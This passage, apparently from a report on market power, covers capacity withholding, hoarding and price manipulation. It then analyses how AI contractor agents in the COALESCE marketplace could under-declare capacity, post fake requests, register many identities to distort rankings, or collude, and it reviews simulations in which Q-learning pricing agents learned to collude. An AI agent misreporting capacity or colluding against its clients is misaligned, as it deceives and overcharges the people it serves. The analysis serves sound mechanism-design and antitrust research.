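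Qin and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any given average price, a battery's best offer can be arbitrarily high if its owner expects large enough price swings and the market has no price cap. If there is a cap, the best offer stays below it. In their simulations of the New England market, offers rose from $10 to $800 as the expected swings grew, while the average forecast stayed the same. California's market operator accepts this reasoning and lets storage offers reflect the highest price predicted over a period that matches the battery's duration.

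The paper concludes that storage is "an honest player", but it assumes that the storage owner does not intend to use market power. In a simulation where storage grew to about a fifth of average demand, the forecasts that earned its owners the most were no longer exactly those that kept the system's costs lowest. The proof also creates a problem for regulators, because an owner that wants to withhold capacity can justify almost any offer by assuming larger swings, without changing its average forecast. A high offer from a battery is therefore weak evidence for or against withholding, and a regulator would have to examine the forecast behind it.

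Some electricity markets also pay plants for being available, and a plant that accepts such a payment must offer its capacity for sale. In a model of New York's market, Guo and colleagues find that these payments prevent large-scale physical withholding when demand is fairly high, but that sellers can exercise market power in the auction for the payments.

### Building less and keeping some in reserve

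Sellers can also keep prices up by building less capacity in the first place. In *Quantity Precommitment and Bertrand Competition Yield Cournot Outcomes*, Kreps and Scheinkman (1983) study two sellers of identical goods who choose how much capacity to build, see each other's choice, and then set prices. Suppose a unit of capacity costs $10, production costs nothing more, and buyers want 100 units minus one for every dollar of the price. If the sellers could wait to see demand before paying for capacity, Bertrand competition would bring the price down to $10. When they have to build first, each builds 30 units and both charge $40, the Cournot price.

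At $40 both sellers are sold out, so neither can gain by cutting its price, and neither would have earned more by building more. If both had built 50 units, each would have needed to undercut the other to sell them all. In the resulting equilibrium, they pick prices at random between $12.50 and $25, and each earns an average profit of $125, compared with $900 when each builds 30.

This can happen even when capacity is cheap, as long as every extra unit costs something. Kreps and Scheinkman warn that the result depends on their assumption about which buyers get the cheaper goods when one seller runs out. They also say they did not intend the model as an accurate picture of any important industry. Even so, where capacity is scarce, a price far above cost may reflect only how much capacity firms built years ago.

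When the same sellers meet repeatedly, they can use spare capacity as a threat. Suppose the two sellers have already paid for their capacity and try to hold the price at $50, which maximises their joint revenue, with each selling 25 units. A seller that undercuts slightly can sell up to its full capacity for one round, after which both return permanently to single-round competition. The threshold discount factor, calculated as for Lee's sellers, falls as capacity grows.

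| Capacity of each seller | Revenue from holding $50 | Revenue from undercutting | Revenue per round afterwards | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $1,250 | $1,500 | $1,200 | 0.83 |
| 50 | $1,250 | $2,500 | $625 | 0.67 |
| 100 | $1,250 | $2,500 | $0 | 0.50 |

With 30 units each, the sellers can hardly punish anyone, because they can't supply enough to bring the price below $40. More capacity makes undercutting more tempting, but in this example it increases the punishment by more. Sellers can therefore retaliate with the same capacity they leave idle to keep the price up.

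Some threats are not credible. Kreps and Scheinkman describe an equilibrium in which each seller threatens to charge nothing if the other builds more than the Cournot amount. But if a rival built 33 units instead of 30, the first seller could charge $37 and take in $1,110, so in a game played once it would have no reason to give its goods away.

### Hoarding as a way to raise rivals' costs

Paying for idle capacity may be profitable if it raises rivals' costs, as Salop and Scheffman explain in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). Rivals whose costs rise produce less or charge more, and either response helps the firm that caused the increase. Their condition is that the strategy must raise the market price by more than it raises the firm's own average cost, with the firm's output held fixed. They compare this with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until its rivals leave the market.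 A firm that raises its rivals' costs can profit at once, whether or not they leave, and doesn't need large financial reserves to outlast them.

*Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1986) gives formulas for an extreme case in which a firm buys an input it never uses. Suppose only 20 units of the input exist. Small rivals need one unit of it for each unit they make, and their other costs are $1 for the first unit, $2 for the second and so on. A large firm makes the same product without the input for $5 a unit. Buyers again want 100 units minus one for each dollar of the price.

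If the large firm buys none of the input, the rivals use all of it and pay about $22.50 per unit. The large firm sells 37.5 units at $42.50 and earns $1,406. But its best strategy is to buy 7.5 units of the input, which it does not need, and leave them unused. The price of the input rises to $30, the rivals make only 12.5 units, and the large firm takes over the sales they lose. Even after spending $225 on the unused input, it earns $1,463, which is 4% more.

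Buyers still pay $42.50, because the large firm replaces everything its rivals no longer make. If it could not expand, its most profitable choice would be to buy 3.75 units of the input, and buyers would pay $46.25. The rivals are worse off in both cases, but the harm to buyers depends on whether the large firm can serve its rivals' former customers.

The 4% gain is small. The first idle unit costs less than $25 and frees up a sale on which the firm makes $37.50, but each further purchase raises the price of all the input the firm buys. Beyond 15 units, the firm would earn less than if it had bought none. Holding costs are especially high for capacity that expires, because someone who hoards an hour of computing time has to pay again for the next hour.

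New supply limits hoarding more tightly. If suppliers could provide any amount of the input at $22.50, the firm's purchases would neither raise the price nor leave its rivals short. Hoarding therefore suits markets where capacity takes a long time to build, and it is profitable only until the new capacity arrives. Rivals can also protect themselves, for instance by reserving what they need in advance. A firm may even find a cheaper way to deny its rivals an input than buying it. *Exclusion and Antitrust* describes a case in which the aluminium producer Alcoa allegedly contracted with electric utilities in 1914 to deny power to its rivals, and bought no power from those utilities itself.

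Reselling the idle capacity would recover some of the cost, but each unit sold goes to someone who will use it, which lowers the price again. A hoarder that relies on resale for its profit has the same difficulty as a trader who tries to profit by moving a share price.

### Why buying and selling usually loses money

Suppose a share's price starts at $100, and each share a trader buys raises it by $1 while each share it sells lowers it by $1. The trader buys nine shares one at a time, paying $101 for the first and $109 for the last, or $945 in all. It then sells them one at a time for $108 down to $100, or $936 in all. The trader has lost $9, and the price has returned to $100. Aggarwal and Wu (2006), in *Stock Market Manipulations*, call this the unravelling problem.

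Huberman and Stanzl (2004), in *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*, define a round trip as a series of trades in which the amounts bought and sold are equal, and price manipulation as a round trip with a positive expected profit. They distinguish a trade's lasting effect on the price from a temporary effect that doesn't change the price of later trades. If the lasting effect of a trade of a given size doesn't change over time, price manipulation is possible unless that effect is proportional to the trade's size. Conversely, *A Stochastic Thermodynamics Approach to Price Impact and Round-Trip Arbitrage* (2025) proves that if lasting effects are proportional to trade size and trading costs rise steeply enough with trading speed, every round trip loses money on average.

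Manipulation can pay if the effect of a trade grows with the square root of its size rather than in proportion to it. Nine separate purchases still raise the price from $100 to $109, but one sale of nine shares lowers it by only $3. The trader sells them all at $106, takes in $954 and makes $9. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, cite many studies in which the immediate effect of individual trades flattens out with size in this way. Profiting from this is not easy, because traders have to estimate the effect from noisy prices, and an error can wipe out the profit. Huberman and Stanzl also suggest that some of these studies may have mistaken temporary effects for lasting ones.

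Purchases may also move prices more than sales do. People often sell shares because they need cash, whereas few people urgently need to buy, so a purchase is more likely to come from someone with private information about the shares' value. *Stock Price Manipulation, Market Microstructure and Asymmetric Information* (Allen and Gorton, 1991) shows that an uninformed trader can sometimes profit by buying, which raises the price a lot, and then selling, which lowers it less.

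### Being mistaken for someone who knows

Other investors' beliefs matter even more in *Stock-Price Manipulation* by Allen and Gale (1992). In its model, a manipulator with no private information can profit by buying and selling shares, without spreading rumours, if investors think the manipulator might be informed.

Suppose a share is worth $100 without news and $120 if good news is on the way, and that half of all large buyers have heard the news. When investors see a large purchase, they can't tell which kind of buyer made it, so they value the share at $110, which is right on average. A manipulator that bought below $110 can sell at that price before the truth comes out. The opportunity shrinks as more manipulators use it, because informed buyers then make up a smaller share of large buyers. If only one large buyer in ten were informed, a large purchase would raise the price to just $102.

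Aggarwal and Wu add investors who study prices and trading volumes to work out what informed traders know. These investors normally make prices more accurate. But when a manipulator may be present, more of them means more competition for the shares, which makes manipulation more profitable and can make prices less accurate.

Followers don't need to reason so carefully. In the nine-share example, the trader breaks even if other people's buying adds just $1 to the price before it sells. If their buying adds $10, the trader sells at prices falling from $118 to $110 and makes $81. *Positive Feedback Investment Strategies and Destabilizing Rational Speculation* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1989) considers investors who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall. Speculators usually steady prices by trading against other people's mistakes, but when these investors are in the market, speculators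 may profit by buying early and setting off the trend.

Some evidence from real markets fits these theories. Aggarwal and Wu collected 142 manipulation cases from US enforcement records between 1990 and 2001, and found that prices were higher when the manipulators sold than when they bought. The sample includes only manipulators whom the authorities pursued, mostly in small, thinly traded markets. Most also spread rumours, traded with themselves or did something similar, so the cases are weak evidence that manipulators can profit through trading alone.

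A market's rules can also keep the price from adjusting. In August 2004, Citigroup sold €11 billion of European government bonds within two minutes on a trading system that required dealers to keep quoting buying and selling prices close together. It bought back €4 billion before many dealers stopped trading, and made €15 million.

### Contracts tied to the price

A trader may accept a loss on the round trip if it owns something else whose value depends on the price. *Meta-CTA Trading Strategies and Rational Market Failures* (2022) gives the condition

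$$N\,\Delta S \;\ge\; N_r\,\Delta C$$

where $N$ is the number of units the trader holds, $\Delta S$ is the change in price, $N_r$ is the number of units in the round trip and $\Delta C$ is the cost of the round trip per unit.

The nine-share round trip costs the trader $1 a share, or $9 in total. If the trader also has a contract that pays it the rise in price on 100 shares, and the contract is settled when the price is $109, it gains $900 on the contract. Owning 100 actual shares would be less useful, because the trader would have to sell them to collect the gain, and its sales would push the price back down.

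Such a contract can make withholding profitable, as can the rights to price gaps between Australian regions. If demand in the electricity auction is 81 units, firm A can raise the price to $60 only by selling nothing, so it has no reason to. But if it holds a contract that pays the difference between the auction price and $20 on each of 50 units, it earns $2,000 by shutting down.

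## A worked example: a market in which AI agents hire one another

An AI agent that lacks the hardware or skill for part of a job could hire another agent to do it. The cryptocurrency exchange OKX has opened a marketplace for this, according to PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026). Bhatt, Del Rosario and colleagues proposed rules for such a market in *COALESCE* (2025). They concede that collusion, price manipulation and capacity hoarding could undermine their economic assumptions, and that they did not model any of these strategies. But their published price formula makes it possible to work out what sellers could gain from them.

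### How an agent decides whether to hire

In COALESCE, the agent with work to do is the client, and the agents it might hire are contractors. The client splits its job into subtasks and takes the following steps for each one.

1. It estimates what the subtask would cost to do itself, including computing time, memory, electricity, wear on its hardware and the value of other work it would have to put off.
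2. It gives each contractor a skill score, based on the skills the contractor declares, how well they fit the task and past results. It sets aside contractors that score below 0.7.
3. With a probability of 10%, it hires a contractor at random. It draws from all the candidates, including those it has just set aside.
4. Otherwise, it estimates the outside cost of each remaining contractor. This is the contractor's price plus the cost of sending data, checking and using the result, delays and possible failure.
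5. It scores these contractors on cost, reliability, speed and security with a method called TOPSIS. The method combines the best value on each criterion into an imaginary best contractor, and the worst values into an imaginary worst one. A real contractor scores close to 1 if it is near the best and far from the worst.
6. It hires the top scorer if the score is above 0.6 and the client's confidence in the decision is above 0.8. If not, it does the subtask itself.

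The random choice in step 3, known as epsilon-greedy exploration, gives the client a chance to learn about contractors it would otherwise never try.

### A price formula that rewards under-declaring

Contractor $j$ charges the following price for task $T$:

$$P_j(T)=P_{\text{base}}\times\left(1+\alpha\,\frac{D-S_{\text{available}}}{S_{\text{total}}}\right)\times\beta(T)$$

Here $D$ is current demand, $\alpha$ is the sensitivity of the price to demand, and $\beta$ is higher for complex tasks. The price rises when capacity is scarce and falls when it is plentiful. But the contractors report how much capacity is available, and Bhatt and colleagues assume they do so honestly.

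Suppose the base price, the sensitivity and the complexity factor are all 1. Clients need 50 units of work, and two contractors can each supply 50 units at a cost of 0.2 per unit. COALESCE doesn't specify the next three points, so suppose also that demand is fixed, that total supply means the actual capacity of 100 units, and that contractors share the work in proportion to the capacity they declare. If both contractors declare their full capacity, the price is 1 + (50 − 100)/100, or 0.5. Each sells 25 units and makes a profit of 7.5.

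If one contractor declares only 25 units, the price rises to 0.75. The contractor then gets a third of the work instead of half, but earns 0.55 on each unit instead of 0.3, so its profit goes up. If both declare 25, the price is 1.

| A contractor's profit | Rival declares 50 | Rival declares 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor declares 50 | 7.5 | 18.3 |
| Contractor declares 25 | 9.2 | 20.0 |

Whatever its rival does, a contractor earns more by declaring 25, so neither contractor needs an agreement or has to value future profits. The clients' bill doubles from 25 to 50, even though total capacity is twice what they need.

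Neither contractor is a pivotal seller, because the other could do all the work alone. In the electricity auction, withholding by a non-pivotal seller had no effect on the price. But COALESCE's formula raises the price with each unit a contractor withholds, even when spare capacity is plentiful.

The result does not depend much on the added assumptions. If total supply meant declared supply, under-declaring alone would earn 7.8 instead of 9.2, which is still more than 7.5. At a price of 0.75, the contractor gains if it sells at least 14 of the 50 units, so it doesn't need a full third of the work.

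Under-declaring would be hard to detect. COALESCE includes ways to verify that a contractor has the hardware it claims, but showing that it has no more than that is much harder. Each contractor sells exactly the 25 units it declared, so neither turns work away. If they can declare any amount, each does best by declaring 32.5 units, or 65% of what it has. Bhatt and colleagues let availability in their simulations vary between 60% and 100%, so 65% would look like ordinary variation.

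The number of contractors matters more. The next table divides the same 100 units equally among them.

| Contractors | Price if each declares what is best for itself | Price if they agree on the most profitable total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| 5 or more | 0.50 | 1.00 |

With five or more, a contractor acting alone has no reason to under-declare, and only collusion would raise the price.

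The closest real case may be ride-hailing. *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility* (Schröder, Storch and colleagues, 2020) cites reports that Uber drivers at Reagan National Airport in Washington deliberately created shortages to push up fares. Drivers can switch off their apps, wait for the fare to rise and switch them on again to take a customer. In a model with two drivers, this is profitable when demand is high, but when demand is low, a driver who goes offline risks losing the only customer to the other. The researchers also recorded prices on 137 routes around the world and found price surges like those in Washington on several of them. They could not see how many drivers were online, so the prices suggest withholding but don't prove it.

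### What weakens the incentive

If the base price is 1, a contractor acting alone gains by declaring half only if the sensitivity is greater than 1 minus the unit cost.

| Sensitivity | Unit cost | Each, if both declare 50 | A contractor that alone declares 25 | Each, if both declare 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 7.5 | 9.2 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 13.75 | 11.25 | 20 |
| 1 | 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 25 |
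| 1 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 5.8 | 15 |

With a less sensitive price, a contractor no longer gains by under-declaring on its own. At a sensitivity of 0.5, however, both contractors would still earn more if both under-declared, so they still have a reason to collude. A discount factor of 0.29 would be enough to sustain the collusion if they punished cheating by returning permanently to honest declarations. A higher unit cost makes under-declaring more attractive, as the general condition for withholding implies.

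Clients can also do the work themselves. If that costs a client 0.8 per unit, the two contractors will sell nothing if they declare 25 units each, because the price will be 1. But they could each declare 35 units, which sets the price at 0.8 and earns each of them 15, still twice the honest profit. If checking and using a contractor's work costs the client another 0.1 per unit, the most the contractors can charge is 0.7.

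This cap is weakest when clients most need it. A client's own cost includes the value of the work it would have to put off, so a busy client will accept a higher price, and a client without the necessary hardware has no alternative to hiring. The cap also works only if the client compares its own cost with the cost of hiring. In the published algorithm, the client calculates its own cost, but the final test uses only the contractor's score and the client's confidence. TOPSIS scores compare contractors with one another, so with the standard version of the method and unchanged weights, the scores would stay the same if every contractor's cost doubled.

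*Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) describes an experimental market without such a cap, in which 25 language-model agents post tasks, bid for them, carry them out and pay each other. No agent may do its own tasks. If a task attracts no bids, its reward rises until an agent accepts it. The agents could therefore raise their pay by all declining to bid, but each would risk losing the task to another that accepted sooner.

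### Exploiting the random choice

COALESCE assigns some tasks at random, regardless of price. Suppose a client has 1,000 tasks and ten contractors, and assigns about 100 of the tasks at random, ten to each contractor. A contractor that asks 100 for a task that costs it 0.2 will probably never win on its score, but it makes a profit of 998 on its ten random tasks. A contractor that won all 900 of the other tasks at a price of 0.5 would make a profit of 270 on them.

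Bhatt and colleagues let clients set a maximum budget for a task, although the published algorithm has no step that enforces it before the random choice. With a limit of 1, the overpriced contractor would earn 8 instead of 998. The contractor would then do best by charging exactly the limit, so a client that sets a high limit would still overpay. To avoid paying more than the work is worth to it, a client would have to set the limit no higher than its own cost of doing the task, minus the cost of checking and using the result.

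A contractor can also register under many names to get more of the tasks that are assigned at random. If it has nine rivals with one identity each, it gets 10% of these tasks with one identity, 53% with ten and 91% with 91. New identities are easy to create, because a contractor may need only a short file on a web server to advertise itself.

Extra identities can also distort the scores. *TOPSIS-RAD* (2026) reviews research showing that adding or removing an alternative can reverse a TOPSIS ranking, because the method measures each candidate against the best and worst values in the current set. Suppose contractor X asks 0.50 and is 80% reliable, contractor Y asks 0.75 and is 95% reliable, and the client scores them only on price and reliability, weighted equally. Standard TOPSIS gives X a score of 0.70 and Y 0.30. Y's owner then registers a second identity that asks 5 and appears to be 80%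 reliable. The gap between 0.50 and 0.75 is small compared with a price of 5, so the scores change to 0.90 for X and 0.94 for Y. The client now hires Y, and may sometimes pick the second identity at random and pay 5.

Buyers that read offers carefully are harder to exploit. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a used-car market in which one dishonest seller ran several of the twelve seller identities and replaced any whose reputation had collapsed. When the seller ran nine of the twelve, it took only 10–17% of revenue from buyers run by three leading language models. However, the buyers also became more cautious, making about 40% fewer bids than when the seller had three identities.

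Bhatt and colleagues suggest replacing the random choice with a more systematic method such as UCB1, which adds a bonus to each option's average result so far. The bonus is larger for options it has rarely tried. Shin, Lee and Ok (2021), in *Multi-armed Bandit Algorithm against Strategic Replication*, prove that UCB1 also rewards copies, because every new identity gets its own bonus. They propose choosing an owner first and then one of that owner's identities. This works only if the client knows which identities belong to the same owner, and a dishonest contractor would hide that. *Replication-proof Bandit Mechanism Design with Bayesian Agents* (2023) shows that the remedy also fails when owners are unsure of their own quality, and offers a different algorithm for that case.

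### Contractors that respond to the client

Learning from experience helps a client only if contractors compete for its work. *Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies contractors that decide how much of the value they produce to pass on to the client. Suppose one contractor can produce a value of 1 per task and another 0.8, and the client uses a standard learning algorithm to choose between them. If they compete, the better contractor passes on slightly more than 0.8, gets nearly all the work and keeps about 0.2 per task, while the other earns nothing. If neither passes on anything, the client hires them about equally often and both earn more, averaging 0.5 and 0.4 per round.

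The client then gets nothing. Each contractor can maintain this division by watching only whom the client hires, without seeing how much the other passes on. Braverman and colleagues prove that such an outcome can exist for any learning algorithm with low regret in the standard sense, but not that contractors will reach it. They also design a hiring rule that gives the client nearly as much value as the second-best contractor could provide. The rule relies on contractors reporting their quality at the start, so it fails if quality changes over time.

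A seller can also manipulate COALESCE's price from the demand side. If the formula counts requests that agents later cancel, a contractor could post fake requests for 25 units. The price in the two-contractor example would rise from 0.5 to 0.75, and each contractor would earn 13.75. The contractor does better this way than by under-declaring alone, because it keeps its full share of the real work.

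Hoarding is more expensive. Suppose one contractor books all 50 of its rival's units at 0.5 each and leaves them idle. It pays 25 for them, sells its own 50 units at a price of 1 and is left with 15 after its other costs, twice what it earned honestly. But to earn that much, it has to book everything before the price reacts. If the price rises with each unit it books, the bookings cost about 37.5 and it is left with 2.5.

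All these strategies bear on a theorem by Bhatt and colleagues, who say that a client's decisions quickly settle into a stable equilibrium. The theorem assumes stationary market conditions with limited noise. Its proof sketch treats each decision as a move among a fixed set of options (doing the task locally or hiring a particular contractor) with fixed probabilities. Because the random choice can reach every contractor, each option's share of decisions eventually stabilizes.

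Contractors change those probabilities when they adjust their prices or declared capacity in response to the client's choices, and new identities change the set of options. Conditions may also change without deliberate manipulation. In another simulation by Karten and colleagues, five firms run by Google's Gemini 3 Flash cut their prices below cost until most were bankrupt, and prices then ended up at more than three times cost.

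The theorem also gives clients little protection when conditions are stable. If both contractors always declare 25 units, nothing in the market changes and the client's decisions settle as the theorem predicts, but the client still pays twice the honest price.

### The reported savings

Bhatt and colleagues report that COALESCE reduced costs by an average of 41.8% in 239 simulated runs. They drew contractors' prices and availability from probability distributions, so no contractor could choose to withhold capacity. In the two-contractor example, a client that would spend 1.2 per unit to do the work itself saves 58% if both contractors are honest, but only 17% if both declare 25 units. The paper is also inconsistent about the one-day simulation runs, for which its table shows a saving of 27.1% and its text gives 0%.

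Bhatt and colleagues report that a test with real language models saved 20.3% over 240 tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the prices. They put the cost of doing a task locally at $0.00002, while contractors charged $0.80, $1.50 or $2.00. Doing all 240 tasks locally would have cost about half a cent. The client outsourced 11.4% of them, about 27 tasks, which would have cost at least $21.60. At these prices, outsourcing would have raised the client's costs by a factor of at least 4,500. The paper also claims a saving of 344.4% on one task, but a client cannot save more than 100% of a cost unless the contractor pays the client.

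In a smaller test without the random choice, the reported saving was only 1.9%. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that exploration is essential for finding good contractors. But in the larger test, the share of tasks the client assigned at random was also 11.4%, so the scoring method seems never to have selected a contractor. When choosing at random, the client apparently hired contractors that charged at least 40,000 times its own cost.

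## Simulations with trial-and-error pricing algorithms

The theory of repeated competition allows almost any price, so researchers have run pricing algorithms against each other to see which prices they reach. Most of these simulations use Q-learning.

### One step of Q-learning

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), set off this research. It uses the two-seller version of Lee's market, with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.93. Each seller chooses among 15 prices from 1.43 to 1.97. It stores only the two prices from the previous round, which gives 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations, so its table holds 225 × 15 = 3,375 estimates of long-run value.

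Suppose a seller charges price $a$ in situation $s$, earns a profit of $\pi$ and then faces situation $s'$. It changes one estimate in the table:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a)=(1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a)+\alpha\left[\pi+\delta\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ is the weight on new information, and $\delta$ is the discount factor, here 0.95.

For example, suppose both sellers charged 1.78 in the last round. If they carry on, each earns 0.323 a round, which is worth 6.46 in total. One seller now tries 1.66 and earns 0.352. Its old estimate for that price was 6.00, and its best estimate for the situation it has just entered is 6.10. With a learning rate of 0.15, the new estimate is

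$$0.85\times 6.00+0.15\times(0.352+0.95\times 6.10)=6.02$$

The other 3,374 estimates do not change. If the seller repeated this experiment many times with the same result, the estimate would approach 6.15. That is less than 6.46, so the seller would keep charging 1.78. But if the situation after the price cut were also worth 6.46, the estimate would approach 6.49 and the seller would start to undercut. A rival that responds to price cuts lowers the value of the situation that follows them, so the table comes to reflect punishment even though nothing in the program refers to punishment.

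A seller that always chose the price with the highest estimate would leave most of the estimates in its table untested. Calvano's sellers therefore sometimes pick a price at random, with a probability that starts at 100% and falls over time. In the main experiment, the probability is still 67% after 100,000 rounds and about 2% after a million.

### Sellers that punish price cuts

Calvano and colleagues tested 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, with 1,000 runs of each. The two sellers could not communicate and had no instructions to collude. The researchers counted a run as settled once neither seller's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds, and nearly all runs settled. The average collusion index was between 0.70 and 0.90 for every combination, and 0.85 in the main experiment.

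To find out why the sellers did not undercut each other, the researchers waited until prices had settled and then forced one seller to cut its price for a single round. In the next round the rival cut its price too. Where both had been charging 1.78, the rival's price fell to about 1.54, whatever the size of the first cut. Both then raised their prices gradually, and in most cases they returned to their original prices after five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the seller that cut its price first lost money overall.

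After a small forced cut, both sellers cut their prices further. This is some of the best evidence in the study, because prices that were only returning to their usual level would have risen.

The index also changed with the market, mostly as the theory of collusion predicts.

| Market | Collusion index |
|---|---|
| Two identical sellers | 0.85 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 |
| Four sellers | 0.56 |
| One of two sellers has a cost of 0.25 instead of 1 | 0.71 |
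| A second seller enters and leaves at random | Below 0.60 |
| Two identical sellers, discount factor of 0.35 | 0.16 |

An index of 0.16 is close to the competitive level, since the limited choice of prices could by itself produce an index of 0.12. Sellers with no memory of past prices also priced close to the competitive level. Random entry did the most damage to collusion between patient sellers. Punishments became mild, and undercutting was profitable in a sizeable share of cases.

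### Sellers that take turns

Calvano's sellers set their prices simultaneously, which two real programs would rarely do. In *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, Klein (2018) made Q-learning sellers take turns instead. The sellers offered identical goods with no production cost, chose among seven prices from 0 to 1, and considered only the rival's current price. In 667 of 1,000 runs, they ended with profits above the competitive level, and neither could have gained by changing its strategy. In 241 of those runs, they earned the full monopoly profit. When Klein forced one seller to cut its price in these 241 runs, prices fell for several rounds, and that seller lost more than it gained from the cut.

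With 25 prices to choose from, hardly any runs ended in a Nash equilibrium. The sellers usually undercut each other in small steps until one jumped back to a high price and the cycle restarted. The same seller always made the jump, and the other earned more by undercutting it. Average profits stayed above Klein's competitive benchmark, but this is weaker evidence of collusion because at least one seller could have earned more. The number of prices mattered less in Calvano's market, where the index was still 0.70 with 100 prices.

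### The case that the sellers have failed to learn

High prices may also persist because sellers haven't discovered that undercutting is profitable. Calvano and colleagues raised this doubt about a 2008 study by Waltman and Kaymak, in which Q-learning sellers restricted their output even more when they had no memory and so couldn't punish rivals. Other researchers soon scrutinized the claim that Q-learning systematically leads to collusion, including den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel in *Artificial Collusion* (2022).

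Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, simulated algorithms that operate batteries and found that they soon reached decisions that looked collusive. They suspect that sellers explore too little, and showed that imperfect exploration could explain the result without any sophisticated strategy.

Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025) prove in *Learning to Charge More* that sellers can get stuck in this way. If every estimate starts at zero and all sellers happen to charge the same high price throughout the exploration phase, only that price gets a positive estimate, so they keep charging it once exploration ends. They can get stuck at the competitive price in the same way. The proof gives a minimum probability of getting stuck, but it doesn't establish how often sellers do, because it derives that minimum from this one sequence of choices, which is unlikely if exploration lasts long.

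In *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023), Asker, Fershtman and Pakes attribute high prices to the way Q-learning updates its table. A seller revises its estimate only for the price it has just charged, so its estimates for other prices may be badly out of date. They found prices well above cost even when sellers had no memory or were designed to maximize only current profit. Such prices were less common when sellers had enough information about the market to update their estimates for every price at once.

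Banchio and Mantegazza showed that two sellers' errors can become linked, as the profits in Cao and Hu's example illustrate. Two sellers without memory earn 3 each if both charge a high price and 2 each if both charge a low one, while a seller that alone charges the low price earns 3.5. When both charge the low price, their profit estimates for it fall towards 2, but their estimates for the high price don't change because neither is using it. Once the low price has the lower estimate, the sellers switch to the high price. If they switch at about the same time, they earn 3 each, and neither's estimate for the low price reflects the 3.5 it could earn by charging that price alone. Banchio and Mantegazza found that sellers can keep alternating between the two prices in this way, but only if they explore little.

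### The reply from Calvano and colleagues

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, accept that these failures occur and call them "spurious" collusion, but argue that a particular method of exploration causes them. Asker and colleagues gave their sellers very high starting estimates of what each price would earn and no random exploration. Each price a seller tried earned less than estimated, so the seller moved on to another, until its estimates roughly matched its earnings. It then stopped exploring, whether or not it had found the best price.

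The reply compares this method with random exploration in a market for identical goods, where the cost is 1 and the monopoly price is 2. Without memory, sellers that explored at random almost always settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. Sellers with high starting estimates settled at much higher prices. The same difference appeared when sellers had a memory but were very impatient. When sellers were patient, had a memory and explored at random, they earned more than 80% of the monopoly profit and again punished a forced price cut.

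This is a good answer to the claim that Calvano's sellers simply failed to learn, but it also casts doubt on one of the 2020 study's checks. In that check, the researchers used high starting estimates without random exploration and reported that the sellers learned to collude almost perfectly. Given the later results, some of that collusion may have been spurious.

The effect of random exploration on collusion is also unsettled. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites simulations in which Q-learning sellers that explored enough did not collude at all. In the 2020 study, more exploration tended to raise the index, but too much lowered it again.

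### Telling punishment from a failure to learn

One test is to take away the sellers' memory or make them impatient. Punishment is then impossible or pointless, so if prices stay high, the sellers have failed to learn.

A more direct test is to force one seller to cut its price and add up the effect on its profit over all the following rounds, given the strategy its rival has learned. If the cut raises total profit, the seller has been missing an opportunity. If it lowers total profit because the rival responds, punishment explains the high price. The one-round gain can't distinguish the two cases, because undercutting a high price is profitable for one round in both.

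A response from the rival is not enough to show collusion either. Epivent and Lambin pointed out that Calvano's simulated sellers punish price increases as well as cuts. The 2023 reply notes that permanent reversion to competition would also punish increases, but calls the behaviour puzzling in sellers that learn by trial and error.

In about half of the runs of Calvano's main experiment, each seller's strategy was the best possible response to the other's along the path that prices actually took. Across all runs, the sellers missed out on only about 0.2% of the profit they could have earned. However, the strategies were very rarely optimal in all 225 situations, including those that arise only after a price cut. Most of the punishments for price cuts were therefore not fully credible in the game-theoretic sense, although the average loss of profit across all situations was below 2%.

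The distinction matters in practice because a seller that has failed to learn is easier for a better algorithm to exploit than one that has learned to punish. Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov found in *Collusion by mistake* that some more sophisticated algorithms do exploit such rivals, and they suggest that progress in pricing software may sometimes reduce the problem.

### Sellers that ignore their rivals' prices

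Sellers can also reach high prices without Q-learning, by misjudging how buyers respond to a price. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) studies sellers that estimate a straight line relating their price to their sales. Each seller charges the price that would earn the most in the next round according to this line, with small random changes to keep learning. An oblivious seller leaves its rivals' prices out of the estimate.

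In one of the paper's examples, a seller's average sales are 2.5, minus its own price, plus 0.4 times its rival's price. There are no costs, so the competitive price is 1.56 and the monopoly price is 2.08. If the rival's price tends to rise whenever the seller raises its own, the seller loses fewer customers than it would by acting alone, and it wrongly concludes that buyers care little about price. Let $r$ be the amount by which one seller's price tends to rise when the other's rises by 1. If $r$ is stable and the same for both sellers, both settle at

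$$p=\frac{2.5}{1.6-0.4r}$$

With $r=0$ this is the competitive price, with $r=0.5$ it is 1.79, and with $r=1$ it is the monopoly price.

When the random changes fade, $r$ and prices can each settle at many different values. In Wu and Zeevi's simulations, most runs ended above the competitive price if both sellers explored on the same schedule. If one explored much more than the other, prices clustered around the competitive level. The seller that explores most learns the effect of its own price correctly and responds better to its rivals, which gives the others a reason to explore more. If all of them keep exploring, prices become competitive.

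A seller that takes its rivals' prices into account also earns more than one that ignores them, whichever kind of rival it faces, so ignoring rivals is not a reliable way to keep prices high. The paper weakens the case that high prices arise by accident, but it doesn't contradict Calvano's results, because these sellers look only one round ahead and couldn't have learned to punish price cuts.

### A tournament of standard algorithms

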